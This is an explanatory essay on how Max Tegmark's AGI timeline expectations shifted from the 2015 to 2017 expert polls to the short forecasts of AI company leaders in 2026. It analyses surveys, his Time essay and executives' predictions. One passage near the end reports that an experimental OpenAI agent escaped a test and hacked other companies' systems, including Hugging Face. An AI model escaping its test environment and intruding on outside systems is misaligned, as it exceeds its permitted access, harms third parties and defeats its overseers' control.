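# Max Tegmark on when AGI might arrive: how his expectations changed from 2015 to 2026

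## Life 3.0 and the expert polls of 2015 to 2017

Max Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that he, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark and three others founded in 2014 to help steer powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence, towards good ends. He has written and spoken for more than ten years about when machines might match human intelligence. In 2017 he told readers that nobody knew and that experts' estimates differed by decades or more. Since 2023 he has said that it could happen within a few years. The baseline for that change is *Life 3.0* (2017), his book for general readers on the future of life with AI, along with the polls of researchers he drew on.

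Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every kind of intellectual work about as well as a person. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark defined it a little more strictly, as the "ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans", and used "human-level AI" to mean the same thing. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Pollsters usually ask each respondent for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing, and then report the median. Half the respondents give an earlier year than the median, and half give a later year or say never. A median of 2055 therefore means that the respondent in the middle thought AGI was about as likely as not to exist by 2055, not that anyone expected it in that particular year.

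### The conference polls

The book's main numbers come from two conferences that FLI organised, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Tegmark grouped the Puerto Rico poll with other surveys in which researchers estimated how many years it would take for human-level AGI to become at least 50% likely. The AI researchers' median answer there was 2055, though some of them "guessed hundreds of years or more". At Asilomar the median was 2047, so the expected wait from the date of each meeting fell from forty years to thirty.

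These polls were informal, and Tegmark described them in only a few sentences, without giving the number of answers or the exact wording of the question. According to the captions of the book's group photographs, about 80 people attended in Puerto Rico and almost 150 at Asilomar. They included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but also economists, philosophers, legal scholars and, at Asilomar, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Tegmark attributed the 2055 figure to the AI researchers alone, so it was presumably based on answers from well under 80 people.

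A larger difficulty is that FLI chose whom to invite. Before the Puerto Rico meeting, Tegmark phoned many AI researchers to get enough well-known names to attract the rest. Researchers who thought AGI was close also had more reason to spend several days discussing it than those who regarded it as a fantasy, which would tend to pull the median towards earlier dates. However, at least one prominent AGI sceptic, Andrew Ng, attended the Asilomar meeting.

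The eight-year drop between the meetings is weaker evidence than either median. The second group was almost twice the size of the first and included many new people, so the drop may reflect who came as much as any change of mind. AI had also progressed between the meetings, notably with DeepMind's success at Go, so some real shift in opinion would not be surprising.

The Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which has nearly the same wording as the book's opening chapter, gives the median for the Puerto Rico poll as 2045, ten years earlier than the book does. The book's figure is probably right. Tegmark gave 2055 in two separate chapters, and he wrote that the date had "dropped" to 2047 by the Asilomar meeting, which would be impossible if it had started at 2045. A one-digit typing error would account for the difference.

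### The formal surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The groups were the hundred most-cited authors in AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and participants in two AGI conferences held in Oxford. Assuming that scientific work continued without major disruption, respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

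Only 170 people replied, and more than 40% of them came from the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise. Those respondents gave the earliest dates, which supports the suspicion about FLI's polls that people who attend meetings about AGI tend to expect it sooner than their colleagues do. Yet the Puerto Rico median was fifteen years later than Müller and Bostrom's, so self-selection cannot be the only influence on the results.

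For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader population, machine learning researchers who had presented papers at technical conferences. They reported a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years of the 2016 survey, or by about 2061. Individual answers varied widely. Some respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others put the chance at 20% or less even by 2100. Respondents in Asia expected it much sooner than those in North America.

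The definition was demanding. According to *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, published by the research group AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence would exist once unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

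Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over all human occupations, and reported a 50% chance within 120 years, or by about 2136. That is 75 years later than the survey's date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers gave each participant a random subset of the questions.

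The forecasts for particular jobs make the gap odder. Respondents expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. It is not obvious which occupations would take another eighty years to automate after surgery. Perhaps people who picture whole occupations think of everything a worker does in a day, or of jobs they cannot imagine a machine holding, while people who picture tasks think of benchmarks. The respondents do not seem to have had a settled date in mind before they were asked. The gap was still there when researchers repeated the survey in 2023.

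In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts found that people had reported the task figure far more widely than the occupation figure. Quoting "45 years" as the view of AI researchers in 2016 therefore leaves out their other answer, which makes AGI look much further away.

Wording doesn't fully explain the differences between polls either. In early 2017 the AI professor Toby Walsh asked 849 people when a computer might match a typical person in most professions, the same definition Müller and Bostrom had used. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives the median date for a 50% chance as 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. The expert dates, from a different sample, were some twenty years later than those in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

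| Poll | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, over 40% from AGI conferences | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | AI researchers at FLI's conference | Human-level AGI | 2055 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | About 2061 |
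| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning researchers | All human jobs | About 2136 |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | Participants at FLI's conference | Human-level AGI | 2047 |
| Walsh, 2017 | AI experts | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |

Tegmark concluded from polls of this kind that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know." The surveys support his conclusion, because they are much more reliable as evidence of wide disagreement than as forecasts of any particular year.

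### Three camps and their dates

Tegmark sorted the people in this debate by when, if ever, they expected human-level AGI to arrive and whether they thought it would be good for humanity. He described three schools of thought, each of which included leading experts and, in his view, deserved to be taken seriously.

Digital utopians regard digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and expect it to turn out well if people do not obstruct it. Tegmark's main example was Google co-founder Larry Page, but he also named the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Most digital utopians, he wrote in 2017, thought that human-level AGI might arrive within the next twenty to a hundred years, or between 2037 and 2117.

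Techno-skeptics do not worry about AGI because they think superhuman AGI is so hard to build that it will not come for hundreds of years. Ng, who had recently been chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark in 2014 that he was 100% sure superhuman AGI would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed to ask if he meant 99%, Brooks answered: "No wimpy 99%. 100%. Just isn't going to happen."

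The beneficial-AI movement, to which Tegmark and FLI belonged, thought AGI was likely within the century and a good outcome was possible but far from guaranteed. Russell, its leading voice in the book, made a more cautious claim about timing. He had told Tegmark that the field's advances had convinced him AGI before 2100 was "a real possibility".

The utopians and the beneficial-AI movement had similar timelines but disagreed about whether safety needed work. The dispute with the skeptics was largely about timing. Tegmark described Ng this way, saying that he cared about AI safety but gave priority to nearer-term problems because his timeline was longer. Evidence of rapid progress should therefore matter a good deal to a skeptic like Ng, but it would do little to resolve the argument between Page and Russell.

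### What Tegmark himself said in 2017

Tegmark gave no date of his own. He wrote that there was "absolutely no guarantee" of human-level AGI in his readers' lifetime, or ever, but also no watertight argument that it would not come. He called it a myth that superhuman AGI was certain to arrive this century, and equally a myth that it was certain not to. He cited failed predictions of both kinds. Earlier forecasters had promised fusion power plants and flying cars, while Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

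He explained why forecasting was so difficult by comparing AI researchers to an explorer in unknown country, who sees only the nearest mountain and has to climb it to find out how many more lie behind. In the same way, researchers could not tell how many problems lay beyond the one they were working on.

Tegmark did think the evidence had weakened one common argument, that computers were too weak to match a brain. The published estimates he looked at for simulating a brain clustered around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. The Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, had about that much power and cost about $300 million. Moravec had reached a far lower figure by comparing the brain with the retina. He estimated that a conventional computer needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOPS to do the work of a human retina, and that the whole brain does about 10,000 times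 as much computing as a retina. Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPS, roughly the power of an optimised $1,000 computer in 2015.

Tegmark pointed out that neither number measures what matters for AGI, which is how much computing human-level intelligence requires when engineers are free to design it differently from a brain. That might be much less than a simulation needs. He conceded that many scientists thought a simplified neural-network model could not accurately reproduce a brain's intelligence, and that a simulation might have to go down to the level of molecules or below, which would take far more computing. He concluded that lack of hardware was no longer a strong reason to expect AGI late, and that nobody knew how much progress was still needed in architectures, algorithms and software.

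Tegmark came closest to a forecast when he wrote that many AI researchers thought "Life 3.0", his name for life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software, might arrive during the coming century, "perhaps even during our lifetime". The sentence also appears near the end of the book extract in Scientific American, *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, where readers could easily mistake his report of other people's views for his own prediction.

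Tegmark was just as reluctant to say how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. He pictured it happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, with fewer and fewer people involved. The speed would depend on whether each improvement needed only new software, which might take seconds or hours, or new hardware, which might take months or years. It would also depend on cost. If the first AGI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work, its owners would keep paying human programmers to improve it, and the process would take off only after the AGI became cheaper than the programmers. He thought a fast takeoff, a slow one and none at all were all still possible.

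Tegmark wanted safety research to begin at once, but he was careful not to rest the case for it on a short timeline. In 2017 he called it a misconception that people who worried about AI thought it was only a few years away. Most of those on record, he wrote, guessed that superhuman AGI was at least decades off. He argued that nobody could be 100% sure it would not arrive this century, and that many of the safety problems were so hard that they might take decades to solve. It was therefore prudent to start early, "rather than the night before some programmers drinking Red Bull" switched it on. He compared the expense to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down.

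If the safety problems needed thirty years of work and the Asilomar poll's median of 2047 was about right, researchers had to begin in 2017 to have even odds of finishing in time. The argument holds even if the median was wrong, as long as there was a real chance of an early arrival, and the surveys, despite their faults, showed that many researchers thought there was. Ng objected that worrying about AI risk could itself do harm by distracting researchers and slowing progress. That is a reason to keep the spending in proportion, and Tegmark was asking for a "modest investment", which a skeptic could reject only by being as certain as Brooks was.

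## From decades to years, 2018 to 2023

In 2018, the year after *Life 3.0* appeared, Tegmark was still reporting other people's dates for AGI and declining to give his own. The AI researcher Lex Fridman interviewed him that year for an MIT course on AGI, and the recording became *Max Tegmark*, the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Tegmark said researchers' guesses varied enormously. Brooks expected AGI to take hundreds of years, while in recent polls "maybe half or so" of AI researchers thought it would arrive "within decades". Tegmark said people should stop asking what will happen as if they were passive bystanders, because they are the ones creating the future.

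In 2018, Tegmark thought machines were still a long way from AGI. They beat people at chess and Go and would soon drive cars, but none could match a human child in general intelligence. He said a machine that could independently find a proof as hard as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be "probably quite close to AGI". However, a system might excel at proofs while remaining weak at other work.

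When Tegmark returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2021, he began with recent breakthroughs that had impressed him. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote English that sometimes "really, really blows you away", and DeepMind had produced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the game-playing program MuZero. He thought these systems raised a safety problem because nobody fully understood how they worked, which was tolerable in a program that played Go but much less so in one that ran a nuclear power plant.

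### His bet in May 2022

Tegmark gave an interview to the 80,000 Hours Podcast six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the public took notice of language models (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He said that unless there was a catastrophe such as nuclear war, he would put most of his money on AGI, "and a fair bit beyond it, in our lifetime", though he was not betting 100% on superintelligence.

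Tegmark was born in 1967, according to Longterm Wiki's *Max Tegmark*, so in 2022 he could reasonably hope to live into the 2050s. His bet on "our lifetime" was therefore consistent with the Asilomar poll's median of 2047. It was bolder than anything in *Life 3.0*, where he had only reported that many researchers thought this possible, but it gave no reason to expect AGI in the 2020s.

The host, Rob Wiblin, pressed him on that point. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one estimate, had just moved five to ten years closer in about a month. Wiblin asked why people talked of a few decades and not a few years. Tegmark agreed that progress was "very striking" and said that many things had happened sooner than the experts polled in 2015 had predicted. He called it the worst case, because he had hoped that getting this far would be harder and leave more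 time for safety research.

But he did not endorse the suggestion that AGI might be only a few years away. He said the models were "still fairly dumb" and that their makers picked the best examples for their papers. The day before, he had asked one to multiply 11 by 13, and it had failed. He said people were also far better at combining intuition with step-by-step symbolic reasoning, as Galileo did when he turned a feel for how apples fly into an equation. "Fortunately there's still quite a ways to go," he concluded.

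### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and FLI soon published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that April, Tegmark said that AI's abilities had grown much faster than he had expected since 2014, while technical safety work and regulation had gone more slowly. He also said that humanity would probably meet an alien intelligence fairly soon because it was about to build one.

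His main evidence was language. Engineers had trained GPT-4 largely to predict the next word of a text, and it learned to reason remarkably well from that simple exercise. He had told Wiblin that many researchers in 2015 would have thought this impossible without fundamental advances in logic-based systems and in how machines represent knowledge. Developers had instead taken a fairly simple design, the transformer, and kept adding data and computing power.

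In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark had compared researchers to an explorer who cannot tell how many mountains lie behind the nearest one. GPT-4 showed that several obstacles people had expected on the way to AGI did not exist, which is a good reason to shorten a forecast. But it did not show how many obstacles remain, so it does not by itself justify changing a forecast of decades to any particular number of years.

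Tegmark also argued that GPT-4's design was wasteful. Signals in a brain can loop back, but information passes through GPT-4's network in only one direction, which limits the number of logical steps the model can do for each word it produces. Researchers studying the inside of language models had found facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower stored in huge grids of numbers, when a small database would have been enough. He thought a few modest fixes explained much of the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If so, further small improvements might bring large gains on top of those from more data and faster chips.

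This argument is suggestive, but in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of GPT-4's leap came from clever fixes and how much from sheer computing power, because the company had not disclosed the model's size or architecture. Waste also shows only that there is room for improvement. Tegmark pointed out that Einstein's brain had outperformed GPT-4 at physics on far less training data and 12 watts of power. This proves that a better design exists, but it doesn't show that engineers are close to finding one. Later events favoured him. From late 2024 companies trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which partly gets round the limit on steps, and the models improved greatly at mathematics and programming without a wholly new architecture.

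He also liked to compare AI with flight. Engineers built aircraft about a century before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird. Evolution had to produce birds that could assemble and repair themselves, consisted of a few common elements and needed very little energy. Boeing can ignore all of those constraints. The brain evolved under similar constraints, so Tegmark expected engineers to find an easier route to human-level intelligence and to build AGI before they understood the brain.

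The comparison is a reply to people who think AGI must wait for neuroscience, but it doesn't explain why his timeline shortened. He had already used it with Fridman in 2018 and with Wiblin in 2022, when he was still talking about decades and lifetimes. The only new part of his argument was the evidence from language models.

### The timing passage in *Time*

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for *Time* magazine dated 25 April, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people refuse to look at. In one paragraph, he answered the objection that it "won't hit us for a long time" with five pieces of evidence and a conclusion.

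He began by writing that until fairly recently about half of all researchers had expected AGI to be at least decades away. He then cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might be 20 years or less. Hinton did not rule out five years. His is the only actual forecast of AGI in the paragraph, and it is a loose one, since "20 years or less" could mean as late as 2043.

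The next two items describe what GPT-4 could already do. Microsoft researchers had written that it showed "sparks" of AGI, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had argued that it basically passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Both support a near date indirectly, by suggesting that much of the progress needed for AGI had already been made. But a system that shows "sparks" of AGI may still be far from AGI, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which developed GPT-4. As for the Turing test, Tegmark wrote that people "once viewed" it as a test for AGI. If GPT-4 passed and was still not AGI, the test was easier than people had believed, and passing it is weaker evidence that AGI is near.

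Bengio's own forecast would have served Tegmark better. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* gives it as 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence.

The last item was a Metaculus estimate that superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year. Tegmark called Metaculus a "reputable prediction market", though its users do not trade. The estimate covers only the time between AGI and superintelligence, so someone who expected AGI in 2100 could accept it and expect superintelligence by 2101. Tegmark also used the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for recursive self-improvement. Tegmark thought this process might cut the time it takes for ability to double from years to weeks or hours, but it too starts only after AGI arrives.

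From all this he concluded that superintelligence was a nearer issue than climate change or most people's retirement planning. Even on the slowest reading of the evidence, superintelligence would arrive before a large part of the workforce retired. Adding Metaculus's one year to Hinton's outer limit of 20 gives 2044, and anyone aged 44 or younger in 2023 would reach 65 in that year or later. Elsewhere in the essay Tegmark wrote of possible extinction "in coming decades", which fits the slower reading. He expressed less doubt than Hinton, writing that superintelligence *is* a short-term issue when Hinton had said that AGI *may* be 20 years away or less.

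His definition had also become easier to meet. In *Life 3.0*, AGI had to accomplish "any" cognitive task at least as well as humans. In *Time*, he used a definition from Wikipedia under which AGI need only do "most intellectual tasks that human beings can, including AI development". An AI that can do most tasks will arrive before one that can do them all, so the change in definition may explain some of the difference between his 2017 and 2023 statements.

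Harrison Dupré was not persuaded by the passage. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don’t Look Up”*, she thought the Microsoft paper read more like marketing material. She found Bengio much more compelling because he stressed how little people understood about existing models, which is a good reason for caution but has little to do with when AGI might arrive.

### LeCun and Mitchell

Tegmark and Bengio argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed them. LeCun held that language models had little grasp of the physical world and could not really plan, so human-level AI would need a kind of system nobody had yet designed. Mitchell thought people mistook fluent language for understanding and regarded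 the extinction scenarios as speculation.

In *Time* two months earlier, Tegmark had answered people who doubted that language models could improve themselves quickly. He wrote that Good's argument did not depend on the architecture staying the same, and that it was naive to think the fastest path from AGI to superintelligence was to train ever larger language models. An AGI, he argued, would look for better designs. This is a fair reply about the step from AGI to superintelligence, but LeCun mostly doubted that language models could become AGI. If they cannot, people will have to find the better designs.

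Later systems provide more direct evidence on LeCun's point than Tegmark's reply did. Leading models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and they work as agents that plan and carry out long programming tasks. Developers achieved this mostly by extending the approach LeCun thought inadequate, which counts against him on planning, at least for work done on a computer. Mitchell's point is harder to settle, because people who watch a model succeed can still disagree about whether it understands. That may not matter much for a timeline, since the usual definitions of AGI depend only on what a system can do.

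### The "within three years" remark

Tegmark had grown more pessimistic by the time of his TED talk *How to Keep AI Under Control*, later in 2023. He said that things had gone even worse than he had warned five years earlier, and that he was surprised governments had done so little to regulate AI companies.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site that lists people's positions on AI, gives Tegmark's own estimate for AGI as "within 3 years". It dates the estimate to December 2023 and cites only a "discussion on prediction markets". If this is correct, his estimate shortened from a lifetime to three years in about eighteen months.

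The entry is almost certainly based on a remark that appears in *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. The remark matches the entry's three-year figure, subject and forecasting platform. Tegmark wrote of "how the time left to weak AGI has plummeted from 20 years to 3", and added that this had taken just 18 months and that the figures came from Metaculus. He said people had "better stop calling AGI a ‘long-term’ possibility", or someone might call them dinosaurs.

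He was therefore reporting Metaculus's forecast, not making his own. The collection's compiler warned that some people on the list were citing others' predictions and might not agree with them. Tegmark plainly did not disagree with this one, since he used it to scold people who thought AGI was distant. But he cited it as a reason for urgency, without saying whether he accepted its date or giving his own odds for 2026.

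The December date is also doubtful. The compiler ordered the predictions by due date and put Tegmark's under November 2026, which implies that he wrote it in November 2023. Eighteen months before that was May 2022, when Wiblin told him that Metaculus's forecasts were falling and Tegmark replied that there was still quite a way to go.

Longterm Wiki also dropped the word "weak". On Metaculus, weak AGI means a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the math section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all four and still be unable to do most jobs. Predicting weak AGI in three years is therefore much less dramatic than predicting AGI in three years as Tegmark had defined it in 2017, or even in *Time*.

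### What researchers had expected

Tegmark often emphasized the change by recalling how distant AGI had once seemed to experts, and the share he described as having thought it distant grew over time. In 2018 he said that about half of AI researchers expected AGI within decades. In April 2023 he wrote that until fairly recently about half had expected it to be at least decades away. In later talks and interviews he said that most or nearly all of them had thought so.

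The first two versions may well rest on the same polls, because a speaker who knows the median can stress either the half who expected AGI sooner or the half who expected it later. Tegmark stressed the sooner half in 2018, when many people still thought AGI was science fiction, and the later half in 2023, when he wanted to show how quickly opinion had moved.

If "decades" means twenty years or more, Tegmark's later "most" is more accurate than the cautious "about half" in *Time*. The AI researchers' median at Puerto Rico in 2015 was forty years away, so half of them gave a date at least that distant, and others must have answered between twenty and forty years. The Asilomar median of thirty years leads to the same conclusion. "Nearly all" would be too strong, because some respondents to the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035.

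Researchers' opinions also changed later, and by less, than he implied. To show that researchers feared extinction, the *Time* essay cites a survey that AI Impacts carried out in the summer of 2022. Tegmark did not mention that respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2059. When AI Impacts asked again in the autumn of 2023, after GPT-4, the date was 2047. That was a large change for one year, but the typical researcher still expected AGI to be more than two decades away. Stuart Russell, also quoted in *2023 in AI predictions*, overlooked this too when he declared that autumn that "everyone has gone from 30-50 years, to 3-5 years." He may have been right about the people he talked to, but the field as a whole had not shifted that far.

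Tegmark has made a similar claim about language, that most experts thought machines were decades from mastering it. The surveys support this claim less well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the 352 experts who answered the 2016 survey expected AI to write high school history essays by about 2023, almost exactly when ChatGPT began doing so. The article later qualifies its praise in light of the 2022 survey, and writing a school essay requires much less than human-level command of language. Even so, many researchers had predicted one of the achievements that most surprised the public, and roughly when it would happen, while still placing AGI decades later.

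## The company leaders' forecasts that he cites

In his 2023 essay for *Time*, Tegmark gave evidence that AGI could arrive soon, but none of it came from the head of an AI company. When a journalist asked him in July 2026 whether AGI had already arrived, the only dates he gave were company leaders' forecasts.

Tegmark first quoted the company leaders on the danger of AI, in his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, submitted to a US Senate meeting on AI in October 2023. He reminded the senators that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us", and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all endorsed a public statement on the risk of extinction. He gave no date for AGI, either his own or theirs, although a near one would have strengthened his case for licensing the most powerful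 systems.

A year later, in October 2024, Tegmark did cite their dates in a LessWrong essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He was arguing against a strategy that Amodei had called the "entente", in which democracies would race ahead of China to build powerful AI. He wrote that Amodei had predicted something similar to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He added that Altman, Hassabis, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had all recently called AGI likely in the next 5 to 15 years, but acknowledged that Andrew Ng and many others expected it much later.

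That was a fair sample of opinion, with academics and a sceptic alongside the executives. Tegmark was less fair in writing that Metaculus's date for weak AGI had "dropped to 2027", because a year earlier he had reported it as three years away, or about 2026. If anything, the date had moved slightly later over those twelve months.

He then said that the exact date was "irrelevant to my argument", which was that AGI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it. That argument doesn't require a particular year, but the date still matters somewhat, because researchers would have far longer to solve the control problem if AGI were fifty years away.

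In a July 2026 interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark defined AGI as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human and said, "We don't have it yet." He said most company leaders predicted it for "maybe this year, maybe next year, maybe in two years", while some thought it would take five. That means 2026 to 2028 for most of them and 2031 for the rest.

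### What the leaders had said

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year or within two years. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year or in 2027 at the latest, so his outer limit was again about two years away. The two years in his first forecast passed without such AI, and in July 2026 Tegmark said that even AGI, a much easier target, did not exist.

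Amodei has forecast more advanced abilities over time. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In October 2024, according to The Decoder, he thought that what he calls "powerful AI" could arrive in 2026 but might take much longer. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Critics complain that he always says AGI is two or three years away, but this is only partly fair because the conversational ability he forecast in 2023 is much less advanced than Nobel-level research.

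Amodei also made a narrower forecast that is easier to check. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was not true of programmers in general by September. But by January 2026, four months after the end of that period, he was describing engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what AI produced, according to a blog post by the AI education company SmarterX.

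Altman is the hardest to pin down. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if extraordinarily capable models, able to do things people cannot, did not exist by 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported. A few months later he said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by", a remark quoted in Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*

His colleagues added to the confusion in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When they asked if this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Australian specialists in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) did not accept the claim. Three days after the launch, the Chinese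 technology site 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that OpenAI executives considered themselves 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's remark about already being in the AGI era.

Hassabis changed his forecast most during 2026. In January, at his Davos session with Amodei, he said AGI was five to ten years away. In May he told Axios that it could arrive in four years or sooner, and that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal two to three, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). He had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind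 CEO role*, 2026).

| Leader | Date of statement | What he predicted | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, within two years | April 2026 (missed) |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, that year or the next | End of 2027 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" possible in 2026, but perhaps much later | No final date |
| Amodei | January 2026 | All software developers' work within a year; "Nobel-level" research within two | January 2027; January 2028 |
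| Altman | September 2025 | Extraordinarily capable models by 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Altman | Around the start of 2026 | AGI "kind of went whooshing by" | Already past, in his view |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI in five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI in three to five years, give or take one | About 2029 to 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

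The latest date in Hassabis's forecast range moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months. In 2025 he had told an interviewer that AGI was "probably three to five years away", which means 2028 to 2030. His October 2026 forecast falls within those years. He seems to have become more cautious for a while and then returned to roughly his earlier view.

Tegmark's summary in July was broadly accurate. Musk's and Amodei's forecasts fitted "this year, next year or two years", and Hassabis's forecast at that point fitted "five". Altman's view did not fit, because he thought AGI had already arrived. Tegmark used "AGI" for several different targets, however. He had just defined it by the standard of a well-educated person, while Musk was talking about AI smarter than anyone alive and Amodei about research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Hassabis wants a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind,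 and he has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test for it, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'*. These three targets are all harder to reach than Tegmark's AGI. If the leaders are right about their own targets, AGI in his sense should arrive no later, so his loose wording did not exaggerate how near they think it is.

### Inside knowledge and the need for money

Unlike outsiders, the leaders see models months before release, and they know how much computing power they have ordered and whether the latest training methods are still producing gains. The July interview took place because of one such unreleased model. OpenAI had disclosed that an experimental agent it was running internally had escaped from a test and hacked into other companies' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Tegmark said the agent had worked at its task for four and a half days before trying this.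 Outsiders could not have included that ability in their forecasts until OpenAI disclosed it.

This advantage is smaller for longer-range forecasts. A leader who has seen next spring's model has good evidence about next year but much weaker evidence about 2031. The advantage should make Amodei more reliable than an academic about what AI will do for programmers within twelve months, but it helps less in predicting Nobel-level science, which may involve obstacles nobody has met yet.

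They also have a strong reason to give early dates. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and investors pay more readily for a company that may be two years from automating most work than for one that may be twenty. In 2025 several academics and policy researchers dismissed the forecasts on these grounds. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued that the promise of AGI just over the horizon was tilting debates about the technology in the companies' favour. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, wrote that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence" were the people building it, and that their forecasts had little to do with scientific consensus, according to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*

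The leaders' answers in January 2026 fit this suspicion fairly well. Altman, Amodei and Musk, whose companies depended on outside investors, gave short timelines, while Hassabis, whose laboratory could draw on Google's profits, gave the long one. His later change of mind therefore counts for more than another short forecast from Musk. But Hassabis has something to gain too, because he also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, although its investors are betting mainly on new medicines and not on a date for AGI.

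A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive to exaggerate. O'Sullivan was more worried that people who accept AGI as inevitable will stop asking whether anyone should build it. Tegmark shares that worry, and in the July interview he repeated his 2018 remark about passive bystanders.

### Distrusted on safety, quoted on dates

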